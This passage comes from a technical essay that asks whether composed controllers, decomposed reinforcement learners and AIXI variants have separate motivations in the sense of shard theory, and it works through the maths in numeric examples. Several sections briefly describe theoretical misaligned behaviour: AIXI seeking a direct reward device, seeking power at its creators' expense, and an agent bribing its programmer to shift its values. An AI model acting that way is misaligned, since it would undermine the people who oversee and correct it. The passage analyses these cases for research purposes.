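*u*\*(*x*′|*x*) = Σ *m<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) *u<sub>k</sub>*\*(*x*′|*x*), with *m<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = *w<sub>k</sub>z<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>z<sub>j</sub>*(*x*).

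The optimal controller is an average of the component controllers, and the weight of each one depends on where the agent is.

### The weights in a small maze

Suppose the maze is a corridor of five squares, with cheese at the left end and an exit at the right end. An agent that does nothing steps left or right with equal probability. Each step has a cost *q* of log 1.25, or about 0.22, so exp(−*q*) = 0.8. In the cheese component, the cheese has a desirability of 1 and the exit has a desirability of 0. The exit component reverses these values. A desirability of 0 corresponds to an infinite final cost. Solving the linear equation gives the following values, with equal weights *w* for the two goals.

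| | Cheese | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability for the cheese component | 1 | 42/85 | 20/85 | 8/85 | 0 |
| Desirability for the exit component | 0 | 8/85 | 20/85 | 42/85 | 1 |
| Weight of the cheese controller | | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | |
| Weight of the exit controller | | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | |

We can check the first calculated entry from its neighbours, since 0.8 × ½ × (1 + 20/85) = 42/85. The cheese controller's weight is 42/(42 + 8) = 0.84 in square 2 and 8/(8 + 42) = 0.16 in square 4.

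In square 2, the cheese controller steps left with probability 0.81, and the exit controller always steps right. The cheese controller has weight 0.84, so the mixture steps left with probability 0.84 × 0.81 = 0.68. If the agent steps right, it reaches the middle square, from which it is equally likely to end at either goal. Its chance of ending at the cheese is therefore 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84, the same as the cheese controller's weight. Each controller's weight is thus the probability that the agent ends at that controller's goal.

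Todorov also tried the method on a simulated arm with two targets. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course. This happened because the targets were far apart and the final costs rose steeply around them. With closer targets or gentler costs, the controller would steer the hand between them.

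### Alternative goals and added rewards

Todorov's result does not apply to an agent that simply adds the costs or rewards of its goals. The final cost in the combined problem is

*f*(*x*) = −log Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* exp(−*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)).

Suppose there are two goals, each with weight ½. One final state has a cost of 0 for the first goal and 3 for the second, while another has a cost of 1 for each. An agent that minimised the sum of the costs would prefer the second state, because its total is 2 rather than 3. Todorov's formula gives combined costs of about 0.65 and 1, so his agent prefers the first state, which satisfies one goal completely and does badly on the other. A state with zero cost for both goals has a combined cost of 0, and a state with zero cost for only one has a combined cost of at most log 2, or about 0.69. A person who combined their wishes for food and company in this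 way would therefore gain at most 0.69 from having both instead of one, however much each mattered to them.

A weighted sum of rewards is easy to confuse with a weighted sum of their exponentials. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) sums the exponentials of the rewards at the final states, though it describes the combined problem's rewards as a weighted sum of the original rewards.

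The component problems must also have the same random movements, step costs and final states. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) say in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the key restriction on the whole class is that noise and control must act in the same subspace. The agent can make a movement more or less likely, but it can't produce one that would never happen by chance.

Within these limits, the controllers come closer to shards than the Gittins indices do. As the agent approaches the cheese, the cheese controller gains influence without any change in the agent's objective. This is activation in the sense of weight, but the weights are not independent, because they always add up to 1. With two controllers, one can gain influence only if the other loses it. The two weights therefore cannot both be high or both be low, while Turner's definition requires all four combinations of on and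 off. With more controllers, at most all but one of the weights could vary freely, and those would determine the last.

The desirabilities do not have to add up to 1. In a larger maze, both could be high at a point between two nearby goals and both low in a distant corner. But the probabilities of the agent's actions at any point depend only on the ratio of the weighted desirabilities, so their sum does not affect its behaviour.

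An outsider can remove the cheese goal by setting its *w* to zero. The exit controller doesn't change, but its weight rises to 1 everywhere. If there were three goals, removing one would leave the ratio between the other two weights unchanged. The last motivation can't be switched off this way, because if every *w* were zero, the agent would have no goal it could reach at a finite cost and the formula would be undefined.

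The same controller can also be divided into parts in more than one way. Instead of the two components in the corridor, we could use their sum and their difference. If the original weights were 1 for the cheese and ¼ for the exit, 0.625 times the sum plus 0.375 times the difference would give the same optimal controller, even though the difference is negative near the exit and so can't be the desirability of any real control problem. Todorov deliberately constructed components of this kind to approximate many problems at once. In one example with 24,520 non-final states, 40 or 70 components gave a good approximation over most of the space, though not near the boundary. These components were useful for calculation, but nobody would call them motivations.

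### When each part expects to be in charge

Adding the rewards is more natural for an agent that wants both food and company. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of several subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent calculates a value, Q, for every action and sends these values to a central arbitrator. The arbitrator adds the values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Whether the agent is optimal depends on what the subagents assume about later choices.

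Suppose a person has one part that values food and another that values seeing their parents. One option, "middle", is a quick dinner at their parents' house, which is worth 6 to each part. The other option, "fork", is to go into town and then choose between an excellent restaurant, worth 10 to the food part and 0 to the parents part, and a visit to their parents without food, worth 10 to the parents part and 0 to the food part.

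| Action | Food part | Parents part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Fork, if each part assumes it will control the later choice | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fork, if the person will in fact go to the restaurant | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If we calculate each part's value for fork as if that part will control the choice in town, both values are 10, and fork beats middle by 20 to 12. But the person can't take both routes, so fork gives them only 10 in total. If we calculate both values from what the person will actually do, fork totals 10 and middle wins with 12.

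When each subagent separately uses Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, it produces the first kind of estimate, because it learns the value of acting optimally for its own reward. Sarsa, another standard method, estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Russell and Zimdars found that separate Sarsa learners achieve a globally optimal policy, whereas separate Q-learners do not.

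Changing the arbitrator's rule might not help. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses using the lowest of the parts' values when each part covers something the agent must avoid, but notes that no such rule guarantees an optimal policy. In this example, the lowest value is 6 for middle and 10 for fork, so the person would still make the wrong choice.

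The mistake can also stop an agent from doing anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach either of two goals or stay where it is. Suppose the goals are food worth 10 and a visit worth 9, reaching either one ends the task, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent. If each part's score is calculated as if the agent will reach that part's goal at the next step, staying put scores 9 + 8.1 = 17.1, while eating scores 10 and visiting scores 9. The agent stays put, and because the calculation is the same at every step, it never reaches either goal.

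The agent resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between equally good options, except that the agent neither eats nor visits even though eating is better. Laroche and colleagues note that adding randomness would not help. One remedy is to make the agent more short-sighted. With these rewards, it stops waiting if each step of delay reduces a reward by about half or more. They prove that the problem cannot arise in tasks with no chance, no irreversible moves and no negative rewards if the discount factor is at most 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, this means that a reward one step away counts for at most a third of an immediate one.

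### Why values add for a fixed policy

Once we fix a policy, we also fix the probability of every future the agent might have. The total reward in each future is the sum of the food rewards and the parents rewards, so the expected rewards add up too, as the terms of an additive utility function do. For any policy π, therefore,

*Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) = *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>food</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>parents</sub>(*s*, *a*),

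where *s* is the current state and *a* is the action. Both terms on the right refer to the same later behaviour.

The optimal value is the maximum over all policies. A single policy has to produce both rewards, but when each part finds its own optimal value, it can use a different policy. As a result,

max<sub>π</sub> (*Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>food</sub> + *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>parents</sub>) ≤ max<sub>π</sub> *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>food</sub> + max<sub>π</sub> *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>parents</sub>.

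After the person chooses fork, the left side is 10 and the right side is 20. The two sides are equal only when a single policy is best for both parts. This can happen if the restaurant is next door to the parents' house, but not when the parts have different best destinations.

The same distinction explains an exception to Todorov's rule. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) extends his result to a family of problems indexed by a number α. When α = 1, the optimal values add, and both step costs and final costs can be combined in an ordinary weighted sum. As α approaches 1, the equation for the optimal value becomes *v*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*′|*x*)*v*(*x*′), which gives the expected cost when the agent does not alter its random movements and so follows a fixed policy.

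An agent can use the additive formula to find an optimal policy, but it must alternate between evaluating the policy and improving it. The parts evaluate the current policy, the arbitrator adds their values and changes the policy wherever another action scores higher, and the parts then evaluate the new policy. Laroche and colleagues call planning "empathic" when each part evaluates the arbitrator's policy instead of its own, and show that it leads to the overall optimum if every part can observe the full state.

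The drawback is that the parts' values can no longer be calculated in isolation. In Q-decomposition, the rewards are separate, but each part's optimal action values depend on the other parts' rewards. If visiting the parents from town gave a reward of 11 instead of 10, the person would choose the visit after taking the fork, and the food part's value for fork would fall from 10 to 0, although the food rewards had not changed. If an outsider deleted the parents part, the food part's values would also have to change to match the person's new behaviour.

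### Changing the weights without learning again

If the policy stays fixed, the agent can calculate the parts once and then combine them with any weights. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Reward Bases* to explain how animals can change their preferences quickly. In experiments they discuss, rats learned that one lever was linked to sweet juice and another to unpleasantly salty water. When the rats later became short of salt for the first time, they immediately approached the lever for salty water. An agent that had learned only one overall value for each lever would have had to taste the water again before changing its preference.

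In the model, the reward in state *x* is a weighted sum of basic rewards *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), such as food and water. Each weight *m<sub>i</sub>* represents the animal's current need. The animal learns a separate value *V<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) for each basic reward and combines them as

*V*(*x*) = Σ *m<sub>i</sub>V<sub>i</sub>*(*x*).

When the animal becomes thirsty, it increases the weight for water without relearning the values. Millidge and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that moved at random for 1,000 steps on a six-by-six grid while learning a value function for each of three objects. With equal weights, the sum of the three functions exactly matched what a standard learner had learned from the total reward. The agent could also switch immediately to weights of 1, ½ and 0.

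This model gives the strongest example so far of independence in the sense of weight. Unlike Todorov's weights, the weights for hunger and thirst do not have to add up to a fixed total, so both can be high, both zero, or only one high. Changing one weight does not change the learned values for the other need. Some evidence suggests that brains keep such values separate. In recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, Millidge and colleagues found that some responded most to signs of food and others to signs of juice, though they describe this test as preliminary.

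However, the new combination is not generally optimal, although Millidge and colleagues write that the method gives the optimal value function for any new weights. The sum gives the value of the policy that the animal was following when it learned. Suppose the person in the earlier example learned by choosing at random in town. Fork then has an expected value of 5 for each part, and middle is still worth 6 for each. If the person is hungry and no longer cares about seeing their parents, they choose middle, even though taking the fork and going to the restaurant is worth 10.

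The formula also assumes that needs stay constant. A person who has just eaten lunch might give food a weight of zero and leave for a long walk without sandwiches, whereas someone who maximised a fixed utility function that included their later hunger would pack some. To plan correctly for changing needs, an agent would have to calculate the food values using future weights as well as future food.

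Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same additive property but store more than one policy. They describe each step by a list of features, such as the amount of food and company it provides. The successor features of an action are the expected discounted totals of these features if the agent takes the action and then follows a given policy. If **ψ**<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the list of totals and **w** is the list of current weights, the action value is

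*Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) = **ψ**<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) · **w**.

The agent learns **ψ** from experience and can then evaluate the policy for any weights with one multiplication per feature. Barreto and colleagues give an animal's changing desire for food and water as an example of what the weights can represent.

The agent evaluates every stored policy with the current weights and takes the action that has the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy. If the stored action values contain errors of up to ε, the behaviour can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that this guarantee does not depend on successor features, which only make the evaluation quick.

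Suppose the person has stored one policy for going from town to the restaurant and another for going from town to the parents. Fork yields a total of 10 food and 0 company under the first policy, and 0 food and 10 company under the second. Middle yields 6 of each under both. If both wants have weight 1, fork scores 10 under either policy and middle scores 12, so the person correctly chooses middle. If only food matters, fork scores 10 under the first policy and middle scores 6, so the person correctly chooses fork. The method never produces the false total of 20, because it adds the values within each policy before it takes the maximum.

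It can still miss the best option if no stored policy includes that option. Suppose the person could also meet their parents at a good café in town, worth 7 for food and 7 for company. Neither stored policy leads there, so fork still scores only 10, and the person chooses middle for a total of 12 instead of the café's 14.

Within a single stored policy, the weight for food or company can change without affecting the other's successor features. With several policies, the two wants can interact again through the choice of policy. If food has weight 1 and company has weight 0.9, the restaurant policy scores highest at the fork, and all 10 points come from food. If the weight for company rises to 1.1, the visiting policy scores higher, with 11 points from company, and food contributes nothing even though its weight has not changed.

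## What inside AIXI could count as a separate motivation

Once an agent fixes its later policy, the values of food and company add together. AIXI's equation contains a sum of the same form, but over possible environments instead of goods. Turner infers a single motivation directly from AIXI's single utility function, without considering whether these environments, or the parts of AIXI's variants, could function as motivations.

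### AIXI's equation

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines AIXI by an equation for the action it takes at step *k*. In its usual form, the equation is

*a<sub>k</sub>* = argmax<sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> [*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*] Σ<sub>*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>m</sub>*) = *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>…*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>.

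- *a<sub>i</sub>*, *o<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the action, observation and reward at step *i*, and *m* is the last step of the agent's life.
- *q* is a program that stands for one possible environment, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- The condition under the last Σ selects the programs that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions.
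- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> gives shorter programs more weight.
- Each of the other Σ signs adds over the observations and rewards that might come next, each max takes the best action at that point, and argmax returns the best action itself instead of its value.

The agent has already recorded the first *k* − 1 actions, observations and rewards, so any program that conflicts with them drops out. The remaining programs' weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total would not change which action is best.

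The sum of rewards in the square brackets is the only part of AIXI's formula that specifies its goal, and it has no terms for food or parents. The program *q* that produces the observations also produces the rewards, so each hypothesis about the world includes a hypothesis about what brings reward. Two programs can predict the same observations but different rewards for eating or drinking.

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, wrote the same agent in a form that makes the parts easier to see. Let *h* be the history so far, ν a possible environment, *w*(ν|*h*) its current weight and ξ the weighted mixture of all the environments. They prove that, for any policy π,

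*Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>ξ</sub>(*h*, *a*) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*(ν|*h*) *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>ν</sub>(*h*, *a*).

The value of an action is the sum of its values in the separate environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest total. Here π is the policy that does best in the mixture as a whole.

### Food in one environment, water in another

Suppose AIXI has ruled out all but two environments and has one choice to make. In environment A, food brings a reward of 1 and water brings nothing. In environment B, water brings a reward of 0.8 and food brings nothing. A light comes on 30 per cent of the time in A and 70 per cent in B. If AIXI starts with equal weights, Bayes's rule gives A a weight of 0.3 when the light is on and 0.7 when it is off.

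| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Value of seeking food | Value of seeking water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Light on | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Light off | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

AIXI seeks food when the weights are even and switches to water when the light comes on, which lowers A's weight below 4/9. To an observer, the light works much as the photograph on the shelf does. One part of the sum favours food and another favours water, and the situation activates them in the sense of changing how much weight each has.

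However, the two parts are not independent. Their weights must add up to 1, like those of Todorov's two controllers, so they cannot both be high or both be low.

AIXI considers more than two environments, though, and this removes the restriction on food and water. Let C be an environment where both bring reward and D one where neither does. The probability that food brings reward is now the weight of A plus the weight of C, and the probability that water does is the weight of B plus the weight of C. If C has weight 0.81, A and B have 0.09 each and D has 0.01, both probabilities are 0.9. If C and D swap weights, both are 0.1. If A or B has most of the weight, one probability is high and the other is low. All four combinations of high and low are possible, even though the weights still add up to 1.

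AIXI's wants can also come and go within a single environment. For example, an environment might reward eating only in the hour before lunch, and phoning one's parents only after a glance at their photograph. If AIXI were certain that it lived there, the environment's weight would stay fixed at 1, but AIXI's behaviour would still switch, to food before lunch and to the phone after seeing the photograph.

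AIXI's behaviour also doesn't determine how many environments are in the sum. We could replace A and B with one environment that secretly tosses a coin at the start and then behaves like A or like B. AIXI would make the same choices as it did with the original two, including after it observed the light. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, under a mild condition on the weights, the full mixture ξ is itself one of the environments AIXI considers. We therefore can't work out how many motivations AIXI has by counting environments.

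### Why a belief about reward is not a want

The stronger objection to treating A and B as motivations is that their weights are beliefs. A belief that food brings reward can make an agent seek food, but the agent treats that belief differently from a desire for food.

AIXI cannot expect to move its weights in a chosen direction. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows that the weights form a martingale, meaning that the expected weight after the next observation equals the present weight. By AIXI's own estimate, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so the weight of A is equally likely to become 0.3 or 0.7, and the average is its present value, 0.5. The flag agent, by contrast, could set its flag to food.

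AIXI also has reason to look for evidence that might turn it away from food. If it looks at the light before choosing, it can expect 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.5 if it doesn't look. An agent that wanted food and judged the future by that want would prefer not to look, because looking would give it a 50 per cent chance of ending up with water.

If AIXI knew which environment it was in, it could expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. We would get the same total by evaluating each environment under its own best policy. Without that knowledge, AIXI can't follow both policies, and the best it can expect is 0.5, so 0.9 is an overestimate. Russell and Zimdars's separate learners make this kind of error when each one calculates values as if it will control the later choices. AIXI avoids it by evaluating every environment under the same policy.

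AIXI would give up food for anything that gave it more reward. If it found a device that delivered a reward of 1.1 directly, it would ignore both food and water. Wyeth and Hutter suggest AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever kind of reward they gave it. In the original shard theory, by contrast, the baby's juice-shard is about juice and need not refer to reward.

Even if human wishes are also learned from reward, they differ from AIXI's weights in more than degree. A wish can fade when it stops leading to reward, but nothing guarantees that it fades at the rate the evidence justifies, whereas AIXI's weights always fade at that rate.

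### AIXI with other utility functions

Wants for particular things are easier to find if we change what AIXI maximises. The extension by Wyeth and Hutter, which builds on suggestions by Alex Mennen, Bill Hibbard and Laurent Orseau, allows a utility function with one term for food and another for seeing one's parents. For any fixed policy π, the value of an action is then

*Q*<sup>π</sup>(*h*, *a*) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*(ν|*h*) [*Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>food, ν</sub>(*h*, *a*) + *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>parents, ν</sub>(*h*, *a*)].

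We can split this sum by environment or by good. Evidence changes the weights of the environments but not the two utility terms. If the agent learns that the trains are not running, it expects less utility from setting out for its parents' house, but an evening there is worth as much as before. The parents term is a better candidate for a motivation than environment A was, because no evidence about reward can remove it. But it is permanent, like the terms in Kokotajlo's example, so it activates only in the senses that apply to any additive utility function.

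Some utility functions leave AIXI with no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward only the first time it takes a certain action. Taking it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting for ever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility as closely as we like.

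The utility function also has to depend only on what the agent does and perceives. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) describes a similar restriction to perceptions as the most philosophically questionable assumption of its model, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. If an agent's utility function had a term of this kind for visiting its parents, a perfect simulation of the visit would satisfy it.

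Even standard AIXI can seem to have a motivation to survive, although it has no separate term for survival. Some of the environments it considers can stop producing observations and rewards. A common interpretation treats this as the agent's death, after which it receives no reward. In the earlier example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent chooses action 1, which gives a reward of 1, over action 2, which gives 2 but may cause death. If we subtract 3 from every reward, always choosing action 1 has a value of −2 and always choosing action 2 has a value of −1/3. The agent now chooses action 2 because death ends the negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. AIXI's motivation to survive can thus seem to switch off when only the sign of the rewards has changed.

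### An agent unsure of its own values

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain about which utility function to maximise. As LessWrong's *Value learning* explains, Dewey argued against relying on reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises particular rewards can depart from what people value. His agent instead has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule *P* that gives each function *U* a probability based on the agent's interactions with the world.

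If the pool contains one function that assigns 1 to food and another that assigns 0.8 to water, the numbers can be the same as they were for AIXI. With even probabilities, food scores 0.5 and water 0.4. If the light is evidence for the water function, the agent switches to water when the light comes on. The probabilities again add up to 1, but each is now assigned to a standard of value, which seems closer to a motivation than a hypothesis about rewards does.

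However, the whole pool is equivalent to one utility function. For each complete history *h*, we can define

*u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*U*</sub> *P*(*U*|*h*) *U*(*h*).

This gives every history a single number, and an agent that maximises the expected value of that number makes the same choices as Dewey's agent. We can therefore describe the same agent as having many utility functions or only one. Under Turner's argument, the agent's number of motivations would depend on which description we used.

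Whether the agent has a reason to influence its own probabilities depends on *P*. If the probabilities change only with evidence about which function is right, the agent cannot expect to push them in a chosen direction, just as AIXI cannot. But *P* might let the agent's actions set them, for instance if the probabilities depend on what a programmer says and the agent can bribe the programmer. The agent then has a reason to push them towards the function that is easiest to satisfy. The flag agent is an example, because its utility function, *f* × food + (1 − *f*) × rest, has the form above if we treat the position of the flag as the probability of the food function.

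### Programs that compete for control

AIXI is incomputable, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) constructs a computable version called AIXItl. It considers every program that is at most *l* bits long and runs for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps a program only if it can prove that the program's estimate is never too high. At each step, it takes the action from the remaining program with the highest estimate.

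Suppose one program seeks food and another seeks water. At even weights, their true values are 0.5 and 0.4, and their proven ratings might be 0.45 and 0.38, so the food program acts. After the light comes on, the true values are 0.3 and 0.56. If the ratings change to 0.28 and 0.5, the water program takes over. AIXItl compares the ratings instead of adding them, so it can't get a false total by combining two incompatible plans. It can still make mistakes when a good program has a low rating. If the food program's proven rating were only 0.35 at even weights, the water program would act, although food was the better choice.

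Of all the versions of AIXI, AIXItl comes closest to the bidding in shard theory. An admitted program doesn't have to pursue reward. It could seek food in all circumstances, provided that its rating never exceeded the reward it would earn. AIXItl could therefore contain a real food-seeker and a real water-seeker. Removing one wouldn't change the other's rating, as with the Gittins index. But only one program can control each action, and the food-seeker does so only when no other program has a higher proven reward.

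Hutter claims that AIXItl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time *t* and length *l*, but its computation time is of the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup>. For programs of up to 100 bits, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, and each further bit doubles it.

### An agent that predicts its own habits

AIXI plans every later action afresh. Catt and colleagues designed an alternative, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions from what it has done before. It has a mixture of policies, written ζ, as well as a mixture of environments. Each policy π has a weight ω(π|*h*), which rises when the policy predicts the agent's actions well and falls when it predicts them badly. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

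*Q*<sup>ζ</sup><sub>ξ</sub>(*h*, *a*) = Σ<sub>π</sub> ω(π|*h*) Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*(ν|*h*) *Q*<sup>π</sup><sub>ν</sub>(*h*, *a*).

The policies resemble habits. In the earlier example, a person can have a quick dinner at their parents' house, worth 12, or go into town, where a meal with their parents at the café is worth 14 and the restaurant is worth 10. AIXI goes into town because its plan includes choosing the café. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it is likely to do there. If it gives itself a 25 per cent chance of choosing the café and otherwise expects to go to the restaurant, town is worth 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11, and it chooses the quick dinner. If the chance is 60 per cent, town is worth 12.4, and it goes. Its choice switches at 50 per cent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar,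 since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow. It also describes Self-AIXI as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a model of the agent and a model of its environment.

A habit in this mixture can gain strength from use and affect later decisions, as a shard can. But it affects them only by changing Self-AIXI's forecast of its own actions. When Self-AIXI reaches the town, it compares 14 with 10 and takes the better option, whatever it had predicted it would do. A shard for the restaurant would push it toward the restaurant at that point.

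Catt and colleagues prove that the difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI, measured under the mixture of environments, shrinks to zero on average over time. This holds in every environment in the class, provided the agent is what they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its later choices must not be much worse after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. This condition matters in the café example, where an agent that expects to choose badly in town may stay away every evening and so never see itself choose well. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases.

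A practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in the other two. If the convergence result holds, an agent can begin with a large stock of habits and end up performing as well as AIXI, so we can't tell from good long-run performance whether an agent plans or relies on self-prediction.

### Following one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling produces much sharper switching. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment as if it were certain to be the true one, then draws again after enough steps to cover almost all of the reward that matters under its discounting. If each step of delay halves a reward, for example, everything after the next seven steps counts for less than 1 per cent of the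 total.

With even weights on A and B, this agent spends about half of its first intervals seeking only food and half seeking only water. Only the environment it has drawn influences its behaviour. This lowers its expected reward in the short run. If it has a single choice, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, compared with AIXI's 0.5.

In the long run, it has a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Leike and colleagues prove that, for every true environment μ in a countable class,

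E[*V*\*<sub>μ</sub> − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>μ</sub>] → 0 as time goes on,

where *V*\*<sub>μ</sub> is the best value anyone could achieve from the agent's current position in μ, and *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>μ</sub> is the value that the agent achieves. The class can include all computable environments. The agent therefore becomes nearly optimal in its actual environment, with a probability that approaches 1.

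Under the guarantee, the agent can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer. In one of the paper's examples, a better route might open after some unknown step. The agent can never rule out that the route has opened since it last checked, so it keeps going back to look and loses some reward each time the route is still closed. The agent can also fall into a trap and still meet the guarantee, because every action there is equally bad and so any action counts as optimal. To show that the agent's total loss grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes and that the discounting meets certain conditions.

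Another example from the paper shows how the two kinds of optimality differ. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.95, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, AIXI's kind of agent pulls the first lever for ever, because the reward it would expect to lose while searching outweighs the extra 0.05. This is optimal on average under its initial weights. The Thompson agent draws one possibility after another and tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and so becomes optimal in the environment it is actually in.

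An agent can thus be optimal in this second sense while its parts take turns controlling it. Only one part is in control at a time, however, so the environments themselves cannot activate independently. If the agent drew environment C, where both food and water give reward, it would pursue both, but only because doing so is optimal under that single hypothesis. The division into parts is again a matter of choice. Leike and colleagues point out that if the mixture ξ belongs to the class, we can give it an initial weight as close to 1 as we like. That weight never changes, so the Thompson agent then behaves like AIXI most of the time.

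### Priors that dictate behaviour

All these comparisons assume that AIXI's prior, the initial weight it gives each environment, is reasonable. These weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines how long each program is. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

The dogmatic prior can protect any computable policy π. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but punishes departures with zero reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, values are scaled to the same range, and ε is a small number. The prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. Divided by their total, these weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

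If ε is 0.1, the ordinary mixture has a relative weight of about 0.09. Departing from π brings no reward in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience cannot correct the prior, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions until the agent departs from π. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately.

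The condition that π's expected reward must exceed ε is necessary, since punishment would not deter an agent with almost nothing to lose. If the agent has a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter can choose ε small enough for the condition to hold throughout, and the result then covers every policy, computable or not. For a finite lifetime they also construct an "indifference prior", under which the agent's actions make no difference to its expected reward. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

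The dogmatic prior can make AIXI behave like someone with two independent wants. Let π be a policy that eats when a hunger signal is on, phones the parents when their photograph is in view, does both when both cues are present and reads a book when neither is. A simple program can carry out this policy. With the matching prior, AIXI follows π as long as the expected reward stays above ε, and an observer would see all four combinations of eating and phoning. AIXI would still be maximising expected total reward at every step.

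This construction fails for an agent that cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the distant future cannot deter it. It also fails in some classes of environment where every mistake is reversible, if the agent looks further and further ahead. Leike and Hutter consider the Turing machines behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behaviour depends on the choice of Turing machine. With a bad prior, AIXI might correctly predict only every third bit of a sequence, which is worse than random guessing.

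Depending on the prior, AIXI can behave like an agent with one goal or an agent with several, so the claim that it behaves as a unified agent has little content until someone specifies the prior. But the dogmatic prior does not give AIXI two separate motivations. The description of the prior has to include the description of π, so whoever chooses the prior supplies the pattern of eating and phoning. AIXI eats and phones for the same reason, which is that it expects less reward from doing anything else.

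## Whether separate motivations belong to behaviour or to construction

An observer who saw AIXI follow the dogmatic prior's pattern of eating and phoning might think it had two separate wants. Turner would reply that nobody can tell whether it does from its behaviour. In his view, whether an agent has shards depends on how it is implemented, so two agents could act alike in every situation even if only one had shards. Kwa thought that shards also affect what an agent does, and that we can therefore look for them in its choices.

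### Kwa's three differences

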